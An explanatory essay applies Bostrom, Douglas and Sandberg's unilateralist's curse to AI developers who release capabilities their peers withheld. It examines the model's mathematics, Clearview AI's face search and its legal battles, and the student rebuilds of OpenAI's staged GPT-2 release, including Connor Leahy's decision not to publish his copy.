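# When one AI developer releases what its peers have withheld

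## What makes a release an instance of the unilateralist's curse?

A developer of artificial intelligence (AI) may keep a working tool in-house, or limit it to selected customers, because it expects misuse or lawsuits. But when several developers can build much the same tool, each decides for itself whether to release it, and one release is enough to make it available. For example, Clearview AI sold a face-search service of a kind that Google and Facebook had held back. Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, while well-known competitors kept theirs on their own servers. Outsiders rebuilt GPT-2, a text generator that its developer, OpenAI, was releasing only in stages. Other companies have sold voice cloning that larger firms would not sell, or launched chatbots that refuse fewer requests than their rivals' do.

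In each case, a group of actors could have taken the same step at about the same time, most declined, and one went ahead. The one that went ahead is the first mover, whether or not it invented the capability, and the others are its peers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argued that when many well-meaning actors can each take a step alone, the step gets taken more often than it should, because the actor who most overestimates its value decides for everyone. They called this the unilateralist's curse.

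The unilateralist's curse can explain a release without assuming bad intent, which is part of its appeal. It also points to particular remedies, such as more communication between developers, more caution from each of them, and some deference to the group. Those remedies would do little about a first mover that fully understood the harm and profited from it, so it matters whether the curse explains a given release.

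### Ways to withhold and ways to release

Developers can withhold a system to different degrees. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts systems from 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access, ranging from systems that nobody outside the developer can use to systems that anyone can download in full, including the training data. A developer can also withhold a system but describe it publicly, as Google did with its image generator Imagen.

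Restricted access lies between those extremes. People can use the model only through the developer's own service, or only once the developer has approved them. The developer can then enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut off users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces this arrangement, called "structured access", to the researcher Toby Shevlane. The control is slightly imperfect, because approved users can share a login or, if they have the model's files, pass them on.

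Under a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or weaker versions first and the full model later, and studies misuse in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counted 264 days between the announcement and the publication of the largest version. A developer can also stage a release by type of user. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework. Vetted security partners examined the model first, broader access followed, and the full weights came last.

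Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A developer that publishes them, making the model "open-weight", lets anyone with suitable hardware run and alter a copy, usually without the training data and code that a fully open release would include. Users can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards, and the developer no longer sees what they do with it. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer cannot undo this step, though it can open a closed model later. Even so, not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a Chinese model of 2026 whose makers recommend a cluster of at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models.

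A company can withdraw a service once harm appears, but not a set of published weights. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the curse applies to reversible steps too, in a milder form, because someone still has to spend effort undoing the mistake, and the damage may come before anyone notices it.

### The model and its numbers

The idea comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. Bidders estimate what an item is worth, and the highest estimate wins. That estimate is probably too high, so the winner overpays. Bostrom and colleagues applied this reasoning to decisions about whether to take an action that affects everybody, rather than bids on a private purchase.

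Suppose that N actors can each take a step whose true value is V*. If V* is negative, the step does more harm than good. Nobody knows V*. Each actor has an estimate equal to V* + d, where d is a random error, independent of everyone else's, and each acts if its own estimate is positive. Write F(x) for the probability that an error comes out no larger than x. When V* is negative, an actor goes wrong only if its error exceeds −V*, which happens with probability 1 − F(−V*). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that at least one of them wrongly acts is therefore

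P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and the step is worth −1, a single actor takes it about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor takes it is 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| True value of the step | One actor | Four actors | Five actors | Ten actors |
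|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 77% | 84% | 98% |
| −1 | 16% | 50% | 58% | 82% |
| −2 | 2% | 9% | 11% | 21% |

Along each row, the number of separate judgments grows while each actor stays equally careful. Down each column, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead falls quickly, because few actors overlook a very bad step. "Very bad" is relative to how hard the step is to judge, since the unit is the standard deviation of the errors. If the typical error halves, a step worth −1 behaves like one worth −2, and the chance with five actors falls from 58% to 11%.

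Excess caution does not balance this out, because a step worth +1 fails to happen only if all five actors misjudge it, and the odds of that are about one in ten thousand.

The strength of the curse depends largely on the actors' errors being independent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), the working paper behind the article, acknowledges that real actors are likely to have overlapping information and that a model that included this would be far more complicated. AI developers read the same research and hire from the same pool of people. If their errors were identical, any number of them would behave like one, and the 58% would fall back to 16%. An industry that habitually underrates harm will also release too much, but the working paper treats such shared optimism as "unrelated to the curse".

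An actor that knows about the curse should demand more than a positive estimate. Its decision matters only if nobody else acts, which means everyone else has reached a less favourable view, so it should ask what the step is worth assuming its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that with two actors, each should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds about 1. These figures assume that V* and the errors are each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that every actor knows this, knows how many others there are and applies the same threshold. With four actors and a step worth −1, raising the threshold from 0 to about 1 cuts the chance that someone takes the step from 50% to about 9%. However, it also raises the chance that nobody takes a step worth +1 from almost zero to about 6%.

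Nobody can assign the release of a face-search engine a value on this scale, and the paper acknowledges that real decisions seldom come with precise values. It offers two other remedies that require no calculation. Actors can share their evidence and reasoning before they decide, or they can defer to the group through law, custom or a vote. If five actors follow a majority vote, the chance of wrongly taking the step worth −1 drops from 58% to 3%. As a precedent, the paper cites the American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar the following February could settle on guidelines.

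*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply to the article, extends the reasoning about decisiveness. If everyone follows their own impression, an actor whose choice matters can infer that all the others had a bad impression. One good impression against several bad ones is weak support for going ahead, so the actor holds back. But if everybody reasons this way, holding back no longer reveals anything, and the actor has only its own impression to go on. In equilibrium, an actor with a good impression acts only some of the time. The post gives an example of fifteen actors whose impressions are right three times in four. If good and bad steps are equally likely and both kinds of mistake are equally costly, each actor should act on a good impression about 15% of the time. A harmful step then goes through with a probability of about 43%, compared with 99% if all the actors simply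 followed their impressions.

AI developers are usually in an easier position than these fifteen because releases happen in sequence. A first mover has often seen its peers decline and heard their reasons. Their restraint is evidence the first mover ought to weigh if they expected harm, but a poor guide to V* if they feared bad press.

The seriousness of the curse also depends on whether later checks would catch a mistake. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects, and argues that the researcher should pass it on because years of safety trials will catch a mistake. Armstrong thought the curse was most serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where such checks are missing, and placed future AI in all three categories.

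### The condition of a shared aim

All of the results above assume that the actors want the same thing. Each acts if and only if it believes the step serves the common good, and they disagree only because their estimates contain different errors. Bostrom and colleagues state that self-interest is not the cause of the risk they describe. In a note in the working paper, they treat self-interested actors as a different case, in which what benefits the actor may hurt everyone else, or the actor may overrate what it stands to gain. In another note, they doubt that Galileo faced a "true unilateralist situation" when he defied the Church over astronomy, because it is unclear whether many others could have done what he did and whether everyone involved cared only about the common good.

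A reader's comment beneath *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, points out that where values or incentives differ, the argument no longer implies that the action will happen more often than it should. The commenter is right about the theorem, but this is hard to apply to real releases because mixed motives produce the same visible pattern. If developers differ in how much they value openness, or in how much money they stand to make, adding developers also raises the chance that one goes ahead. Nine refusals and one release are therefore consistent with the curse, with differing values and with differing incentives.

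Even the article's historical examples are not pure cases of misjudgment. Thomas Austin, the grazier who imported a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly expected them to do little harm and was badly wrong, but he also looked forward to hunting them. The staff of the *Progressive*, an American magazine that published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, objected to nuclear secrecy because it left policy to a security elite. They and the governments that kept the secret may have disagreed about what is good, as well as about what publication would lead to.

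The model also simplifies by giving the step the same value whoever takes it. This fits AI products imperfectly, because a face-search tool or a chatbot comes with its seller's safeguards, customers and terms of use. A release by one company can therefore be worse than a release of the same capability by another.

### Rival explanations

Of the other explanations for a release, different values are the hardest to distinguish from error. Solaiman found that personal values around openness weigh heavily in release decisions. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, defended open release as a way to spread control over AI. *Democratising AI* (2023) discusses this justification alongside the worry that single companies decide too much alone. A developer who considers concentrated power a greater danger than misuse could accept all of its peers' forecasts of misuse and still release the model.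 Tse and colleagues likewise expect developers to reach different conclusions about the same model because they tolerate different amounts of risk.

A developer may also release a model for private gain, such as money, status or market position that goes only to the first mover. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) lists both strategic and ideological motives for publishing weights. Commey argues that open release can win users, set a technical standard or turn a competitor's paid product into a cheap commodity, while the harm from misuse falls on third parties. A laboratory that bears only a small part of that harm may release a harmful model even when its estimate is correct. Commey also notes that restricted access protects subscription revenue and keeps users dependent, so peers that hold back may be protecting their income as well as the public.

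Companies also differ in their exposure to blame and to the law. A large firm may decline to release a model because a scandal would damage its other products, while a start-up has none. Armstrong thought small companies had less need to worry about the curse because governments could more easily regulate their products away afterwards. His argument works reasonably well for a service but not for published weights, which stay in circulation whatever happens to the company.

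Finally, a first mover may believe that someone else was about to act anyway. Commey's central claim is that withholding delays only those who lack a substitute, meaning another route to a similar capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* contains a guarded version of this idea. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only after confirming that the risk has really changed and publicly announcing the adjustment. The full clause, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, also commits OpenAI to staying more protective than the other developer, to avoid a race to the bottom.

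This belief is an unusual rival because it is itself an estimate. If it is correct, the release changes little and V* is close to zero. At exactly zero, the formula gives a 97% chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead. If the belief is wrong, the first mover has made the kind of mistake the model describes. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, another of the article's examples, realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told others about his idea. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

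### Five tests

Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the laboratory creation of a virus related to smallpox was a case of the unilateralist's curse. For AI releases, five questions help to separate the explanations.

1. Did the first mover share its peers' aim?
2. Did it differ from them mainly in its estimate of the consequences?
3. Did it gain privately from the step?
4. Did it reconsider on hearing its peers' reasons?
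5. Did it bring the capability forward in time, with harm on balance?

A company's stated aims are weak evidence, since nearly every developer claims to serve the public. The working paper on the curse notes that even mafia bosses might believe they are acting for the common good. Better evidence comes from the first mover's conduct, including whom it sold to, which uses it ruled out, and whether it ruled them out before or after somebody complained. A difference in estimates should also appear in forecasts made at the time. If the first mover predicted little misuse and its peers predicted a lot, they disagreed about facts, but if they all expected the same misuse, something other than error divided them.

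A company that profits from a release can still sincerely misjudge it, and the profit may be why. But the larger the gain, the less an error is needed to explain the release. The most telling evidence, where it exists, is how the company responded to its peers' reasons for withholding, because a company that wants what its peers want has cause to slow down when they explain their worries. Refusing to slow down does not prove bad faith, as Bostrom and colleagues accept that disagreement can persist after full discussion. Sometimes the peers never gave their reasons, so there is no response to assess.

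Time brought forward means how much earlier people had the capability than they would have had without the first mover. Estimating it requires guessing what would have happened if that actor had held back. Commey proposes recording when each model was announced, when a hosted service opened, when the weights were published, and when a given group of users could put the model to work. Judging harm on balance also requires counting the benefits, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral acts have often done good. If a release did more good than harm, it was not an instance of the curse, and the peers had judged wrongly.

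## Why did Clearview AI sell face search that Google and Facebook held back?

Most people know face recognition from phones, which compare the face in front of them with a single stored record. Face search compares one face with every face in a large collection, so it can identify a stranger. Clearview AI, a New York start-up, built its collection from photographs on the public internet, and by 2018 American police officers were searching it. Google and Facebook had each built tools that could identify strangers but did not release them.

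### From a photograph to a name

*The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025), a ruling by the UK's Upper Tribunal, describes how Clearview's search works. Programs called crawlers copy images of faces from public web pages. Software converts each face into a facial vector, a list of numbers describing its geometry, and stores the vector. When a customer uploads a photograph, the system computes a vector for that face and returns the stored photographs with the most similar vectors.

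The results link to the pages where the crawlers found the photographs, and those pages usually give the person's name. In *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, an American appeal ruling, Judge Hamilton (2026) noted that a search can also expose someone's relationships, politics and religion.

Two photographs of the same person never give identical vectors, so the system needs a cut-off for how similar two vectors must be to count as a match. Suppose that a photograph of the wrong person passes the cut-off once in a billion comparisons. A search of 3 billion photographs then returns an average of three wrong faces, and a search of 60 billion returns sixty. A larger collection produces more lookalikes, but also more good leads, because it is more likely to contain the right person. A stricter cut-off removes some lookalikes but misses more true matches.

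Clearview did not have to invent the tools for face search. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed the company in January 2020, wrote in Fast Company Middle East that they had been available online for some time. She called Clearview's contribution "ethical arbitrage", meaning that it was willing to do what others would not. Unlike others, it copied billions of personal photographs without asking the people in them or the websites that hosted them. Facebook had little need to scrape photographs because its users had uploaded their own and labelled them with names.

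### What the large companies withheld

Google is the first company on record to have held back face search. Eric Schmidt, its chairman at the time, said in 2011 that it was the one technology Google had built and decided to withhold. Hill told Allyn (2023), in *'Too dangerous'*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, that Schmidt thought it too dangerous in the wrong hands, such as a dictator's.

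Facebook built a working demonstration but did not release the tool. Hill reported in The New York Times that in early 2017 a Facebook engineer, Tommer Leyvand, strapped a smartphone to the brim of a baseball cap and looked around a conference room. When Leyvand faced a colleague, the phone spoke the colleague's name. In 2021 Andrew Bosworth, a senior Facebook executive, told an internal meeting that a device able to identify someone at a dinner party would be "hugely controversial". IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also records Bosworth's view that wide access to such a device should be debated with the public.

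Three other companies limited their sales in June 2020, during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM told Congress it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition software. Amazon barred police from using its service, Rekognition, for one year, but let organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children keep using it. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

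These limits have held unevenly. In 2021 Amazon extended its pause until further notice. Microsoft's condition remains unmet, and in July 2026 Hamilton described a continuing debate over biometric data in Congress and the state legislatures. IBM's promise covered only general-purpose products, and in 2023 the company took a contract to build a biometrics platform with face matching for the British Home Office.

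The 2020 limits are weaker evidence about Clearview than they appear. They covered software that compares a face with a collection the customer already has, such as a police force's mugshots, and none of the three companies had been selling a search of the whole web. They also came five months after Hill's exposé, so Clearview cannot have ignored them when it launched. Clearview did disregard Google's restraint, which had been public for six years when the start-up began.

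### Free trials for anyone with a police email address

Hoan Ton-That, an Australian-born programmer, and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview AI. It began in 2017 as SmartCheckr, a tool for tracking people across social media platforms, and changed its name a year later as it shifted to face search. Peter Thiel, who then sat on Facebook's board, was an early investor. The company also let potential investors use the app. Hill told the public radio station WHYY that a small circle of billionaires and investors had the app before the public knew it existed.

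Clearview bypassed the slow procurement process through which police forces normally buy software. It emailed individual officers and offered them free trials, most lasting 30 days with unlimited searches, in the hope that they would press their departments to pay. It told them to "run wild" and suggested they test the app on friends and family. BuzzFeed News reported this in 2021, drawing on leaked data and more than 140 public records requests. It counted 1,803 public agencies whose staff had used or tested Clearview before the end of February 2020, running almost 340,000 searches in total.

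The data came from an anonymous source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed it. BuzzFeed News asked every agency on the list about it. Of these, 337 confirmed that employees had tried the software, 210 denied it and most did not answer. The denials are less reassuring because 69 agencies first said no and then discovered that their staff had used it. In Alameda, California, officers kept running searches after elected leaders had banned face recognition. In the summer of 2019, Clearview did not require a supervisor's approval or a case number. It began requiring a supervisor's approval after March 2020, when newspapers had already reported its methods, and a case number a year later.

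Clearview also had customers outside law enforcement. Hackers stole its client list in February 2020, and *What is Clearview AI and why is it raising so many privacy* (Newcomb, 2020) names Walmart and the National Basketball Association among these customers. The department store Macy's was another. Plaintiffs in the American litigation allege that Clearview also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

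Clearview claimed a database of 3 billion images in early 2020, and by 2025 the total had passed 60 billion, according to the National Law Review. The business stayed small by industry standards. Biometric Update's *Shadowy origin story has observers picking at Clearview AI* cited reports that the company had raised $17 million and was valued at $109 million, figures so modest for an AI company that some observers doubted them. By January 2024 the valuation was about $225 million.

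### PimEyes and the general public

Unlike Clearview, PimEyes, a website founded in 2017 by two programmers in Poland, opened its face search to everyone. Anyone can upload a photo of a face and see where else that face appears online. A basic search is free, and subscribers get extra features such as alerts about new photographs. The site's rules allow people to search only for themselves or for someone who has agreed, but Allyn found that nothing enforced this and that TikTok users were identifying strangers for entertainment, including a cameraman at a Taylor Swift concert.

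Giorgi Gobronidze, who was running PimEyes by 2023, told Allyn that critics overstated the abuse. The site's detection tools had caught only a few hundred cases of misuse, such as stalking or searching for children, though this excludes any misuse the tools missed. Gobronidze also argued that PimEyes identifies websites, not people. The distinction makes little practical difference, because a user who follows the links can often work out the person's name in minutes.

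PimEyes had, however, blocked access from 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, because their governments might use it against protesters. It sold to customers in other countries. Schmidt had named a similar danger in 2011, and Google had responded by not releasing face search at all.

### Solved cases and a wrongful arrest

Clearview says in its defence that its searches solve serious crimes, and that the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, gives it the right to gather and analyse pictures that anyone can already see. Ton-That compared the company to an ordinary search engine.

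Both claims have some support. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the police in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, told BuzzFeed News that they had used Clearview in child exploitation cases. The search can also help defendants. In Florida, a lawyer used it to find a witness who confirmed that Andrew Conlyn had been the passenger in a fatal car crash, and prosecutors dropped the vehicular homicide charge against him. The legal argument has had a mixed reception. In 2021, an Illinois judge rejected Clearview's request to dismiss a privacy suit on First Amendment grounds, and the parties settled before trial. But Hamilton observed that the plaintiffs in the later class action accused Clearview of nothing worse than collecting and analysing public photographs, and that objectors to the class settlement had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices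 clearly violate.

Clearview has also claimed more than it could support. In marketing emails, it described its software as "100% accurate across all demographic groups", a claim that Nathan Freed Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said nobody had substantiated. It advertised that it had played a role in one New York case, but the city's police told BuzzFeed News in 2020 that it had not. When Ton-That said thousands of agencies had solved crimes with the tool, reporters asked for examples and got none.

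In the best-known error, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid in November 2022 on suspicion of stealing purses in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent nearly a week in jail. Hill and Ryan Mac reported in The New York Times that a detective in Louisiana's Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office had relied on a Clearview match. The same office had run nearly 4,200 searches by February 2020, according to the leaked data. Searches of billions of faces can be expected to return lookalikes, and Reid was harmed because police treated one as an identification.

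Privacy advocates would object even to a search that made no mistakes. Wessler pointed out that people can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a face. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who wants the technology banned, told Allyn that its wide use would practically end the ability to "hide in plain sight". On this view, the search harms everyone in the database, even people no one ever looks up, and solving cases does not make up for that harm.

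### Letters, fines and settlements

Facebook, Google, Twitter and LinkedIn each sent Clearview a letter demanding that it stop copying photographs from their sites. In 2021 all four declined to tell BuzzFeed News whether they would take further legal action, and Clearview's database kept growing.

European regulators went further, fining Clearview about €96 million in total. France, Greece and Italy each fined the company €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The privacy group noyb, which filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria in October 2025, said the company had ignored the European authorities. Clearview is an American company, so European regulators have little to seize. Vlačihová, in the Czech article *60 miliard tváří* (June 2026), treats the affair as a test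 of whether Europe can enforce its data protection law, the GDPR, and thinks the test is going badly.

The UK is the exception, because Clearview went to court there. The Information Commissioner fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, holding that British law covers a foreign company whose data processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, even if its customers do the monitoring. It sent the case back without deciding whether the fine should stand, as the law firm RPC noted in *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026).

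Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal listed the case for October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Clearview denies monitoring anyone, denies that its processing relates to its customers' monitoring, and argues that work for foreign states falls outside the law in any case. The enforcement notice may matter more to the company than the fine. Clearview told the court that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026).

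In the United States, Clearview has been restricted mainly by the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which lets residents sue companies that collect their face data without consent. The ACLU used BIPA to win a settlement in May 2022 that permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the law. Since then, at the latest, Clearview's customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors.

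In a separate class action on behalf of everyone in the database, Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it offered the class the value of a 23% stake, worth about $52 million at the company's 2024 valuation, to be paid if the company was sold or went public. People whose photographs Clearview had taken would have profited from its growth. A district judge approved the deal in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Illinois, threw out the approval in July 2026. Hamilton accepted the stake in principle but objected to how the parties had divided it. Illinois residents would have received ten shares for every one that went to people in most other states, and nobody had represented those people separately in the negotiations.

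Clearview has kept its main market despite all this. In July 2026, Cushing and Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt still listed it among the surveillance companies that ICE pays. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, a federal agency, was using Clearview months before it announced that it wanted six accounts for missing-person cases (Kimery, 2026, *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*). In September 2026, Lacsina reported in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that the company was also testing a tool that takes a face match and looks for the person's possible addresses, employers and associates.

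### Ethics, legal exposure or reputation?

As a warning to Clearview, the large companies' restraint counted only if it came from concern for the public.

Google has the best claim to an ethical motive, because Schmidt cited misuse by governments four years before Illinois users first sued Facebook over face data. But both companies accepted face recognition itself and declined only to offer a way to name strangers. Facebook used it to suggest names for people in users' photographs, and Google used it to group pictures of the same person. Both later settled claims under BIPA, Facebook for $650 million and Google for $100 million.

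Those settlements show why a large company would be wary of selling face search, whatever its principles. BIPA lets people claim $1,000 for each violation if the company was careless and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. A company that collected the faces of a million Illinois residents could therefore owe between $1 billion and $5 billion. Facebook had the money to pay, so it had a great deal to lose. The mediator in the Clearview case said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. Once a liability was large enough to bankrupt the company, any increase made no difference to it. Legal exposure would therefore lead rich companies to hold back and a poor one to go ahead, as happened here.

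The potential damages have since shrunk. Illinois amended the Act in 2024 to allow one recovery per person instead of one per scan, and the Seventh Circuit held in April 2026 that the amendment applies to cases already under way, as the law firm Sidley explained in *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has meanwhile moved closer to a product. In June 2026, WIRED found code for a face recognition feature called NameTag in the companion app for Meta's smart glasses. Core parts had been there since January, but Meta had not switched the feature on and said it was only exploring the idea (Horne, 2026, *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*). NameTag would have compared faces with profiles stored on the wearer's phone, a much smaller collection than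 Clearview's (SmarterArticles, 2026, *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses*). Meta removed the code a day after the story appeared, when the app was on about 50 million phones (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app one day*).

The publicity changed during that day, while the law and the likely harm did not, so reputation is the better explanation for Meta in 2026. It also fits Bosworth's worry about controversy five years earlier. Google's decision in 2011 looks more like a judgment about harm. Clearview was an unknown start-up with no reputation to protect, and it kept itself unknown for as long as it could.

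### The five tests applied to Clearview

Clearview's conduct fits poorly with its claim to share the aim of public safety. It supplied department stores and let investors try the app privately, which a company concerned mainly with catching criminals would have had little reason to do. It gave up most private customers under a court settlement. HuffPost reported that people involved with the company, some of them active on the far right, had worked hard to conceal their links to it. This secrecy kept the public and other companies from objecting before the product had spread.

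There is little sign of an estimation error either. No known forecast by the founders predicted little misuse. The subheading of The New York Times' *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It* (2020) quotes one of their backers as saying that the technology "might lead to a dystopian future or something". The backer had invested anyway. PimEyes, too, foresaw the abuse by governments that worried Schmidt. Both companies seem to have seen the same danger as their peers but weighed it differently.

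Clearview built a company worth perhaps $225 million, a modest sum by the industry's standards, on photographs it got for free. Hartzog told the Times in 2020 that self-restraint in the industry was failing because there was "so much money on the table". The large companies could have earned that money more easily, but Clearview differed from them in having so little to lose.

Clearview's response to its peers' reasons is harder to judge, because the peers gave so few. Schmidt's warning was public, and Clearview went ahead despite it. Facebook said nothing about its 2017 demonstration at the time. In 2020 the platforms sent letters complaining of violations of their terms of service, which protect their own data as well as their users, and Clearview cited the First Amendment in reply. Clearview changed its practices under pressure from reporters, regulators or courts, but there is no record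 that it did so because another developer had explained a danger.

Clearview hardly sped up the general public's access to face search, since a Russian service, FindFace, had been matching strangers to social media profiles since 2016 and PimEyes opened soon afterwards. It probably gave American police face search several years early, because the companies best placed to sell it to them still had not done so in 2026, although another start-up might have done so sooner. Al Gidari, a privacy professor, expected many more companies like Clearview because "there is no monopoly on math", as quoted in Stanford CIS's excerpt from *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*.

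It is unsettled whether those years did more harm than good. Almost anyone with a photograph online certainly lost anonymity, but the benefit depends on how many cases police solved with Clearview that they could not have solved otherwise, and nobody has counted them. An officer in Tacoma, Washington, ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long free trial and knew of no arrest that came from them.

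## What happened when outsiders rebuilt withheld models?

The companies that had held back face search gave Clearview few reasons for doing so. OpenAI explained why it was withholding the full GPT-2 on the day it announced the model, and later discussed those reasons with someone who was about to publish a copy. Two student projects rebuilt GPT-2 in 2019, both using free computing from Google. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, decided not to publish his copy, but Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published theirs.

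### OpenAI's reasons and timetable

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. Adding that word to the text and repeating the process produces whole paragraphs, which were more coherent than those from earlier models. OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, on 8 million web pages. In its February 14 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It published only the smallest version, about a twelfth the size of the largest, and withheld the training data and training code.

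OpenAI wrote that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample from the full model, and that even on familiar subjects such as Brexit only about half the samples were reasonable. The company called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted that other researchers could reproduce it. It hoped to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss how to handle such systems.

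Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, found that concern about misuse was only part of OpenAI's motive for withholding the model. A senior OpenAI employee described the decision as partly "a symbolic thing". Staff expected far more capable models within a few years and wanted researchers to have practice in withholding by then. They also wanted to raise the risks quickly, before somebody else released such a system in the usual way. In January 2019 Google had published a post about a related model, listing the generation of realistic long articles among its exciting uses.

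The second version of GPT-2, with 355 million weights, came out in May and the third, with 774 million, on August 20. The full model followed on November 5. In the meantime OpenAI lent the larger versions to four outside research groups under contract.

MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers considered withholding GPT-2 a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. Some were annoyed that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. But most of the groups able to build a similar model went along with OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, trained its own version and withheld the larger sizes. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, did the same, though it thought the risk of fake news was overstated. Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion weights and published the code without the weights. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five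 groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

So many actors could have taken the same step, which is the setting of the unilateralist's curse. But their restraint is weak evidence of how dangerous they thought the model was. A Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that publishing would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed, and that OpenAI would probably release the model soon anyway. The senior OpenAI employee believed Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity.

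### Leahy's copy

Leahy had never used TPUs, Google's AI chips, before he started. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the project took him about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. The rest came from a Google programme that lends computing to researchers. When he told the team he was running short, they usually gave him more. He later valued what he had used at around $43,000.

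Leahy told Shevlane that he had seen OpenAI's decision to withhold the model as a large organisation hoarding information, and that putting the model off limits had made it more enticing. On June 6, 2019, he published a long essay defending his plan to release his copy on July 1 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

Leahy also wrote to OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and two of the researchers who had built GPT-2. Clark described the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had, with examples from Russian disinformation about Crimea. After the call, Leahy was more worried about the harm but still inclined to publish.

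Leahy changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the safety of very advanced AI. Shlegeris did not think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, but he worried about the field's habits. He thought a laboratory would at some point build something truly dangerous and would need to be able to take its time without other people mocking it or rushing out a copy. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to be known as the first person to break such a norm, and on June 13 he announced that he would not release his model.

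By then Leahy also knew that his copy was not very good. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, he compared it with GPT-2 on three standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where a lower score is better. GPT-2 scored 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, and the copy scored 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29. OpenAI had helped him find mistakes he had made in evaluating the copy, and he now thought it was less dangerous than even the smallest version of GPT-2, which anyone could download.

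### Was the refusal only symbolic?

*The Hacker Learns to Trust*, an online discussion named after Leahy's second essay, opens by describing the episode as a way to escape the unilateralist's curse. Leahy disagreed with OpenAI, but he set out his reasons, asked for objections and waited. One commenter replied that the refusal was "purely symbolic", because releasing such a weak model would have changed nothing. The commenter also suggested that, after an embarrassing failure, a principled refusal was the best choice for Leahy's standing.

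Leahy accepted the word "symbolic" but disputed the explanation. He replied that learning the copy was weak had at first made him more willing to publish it, since that removed most of the safety worry. He also thought that releasing it would still have helped others a little, because they could have saved computing by training his copy further.

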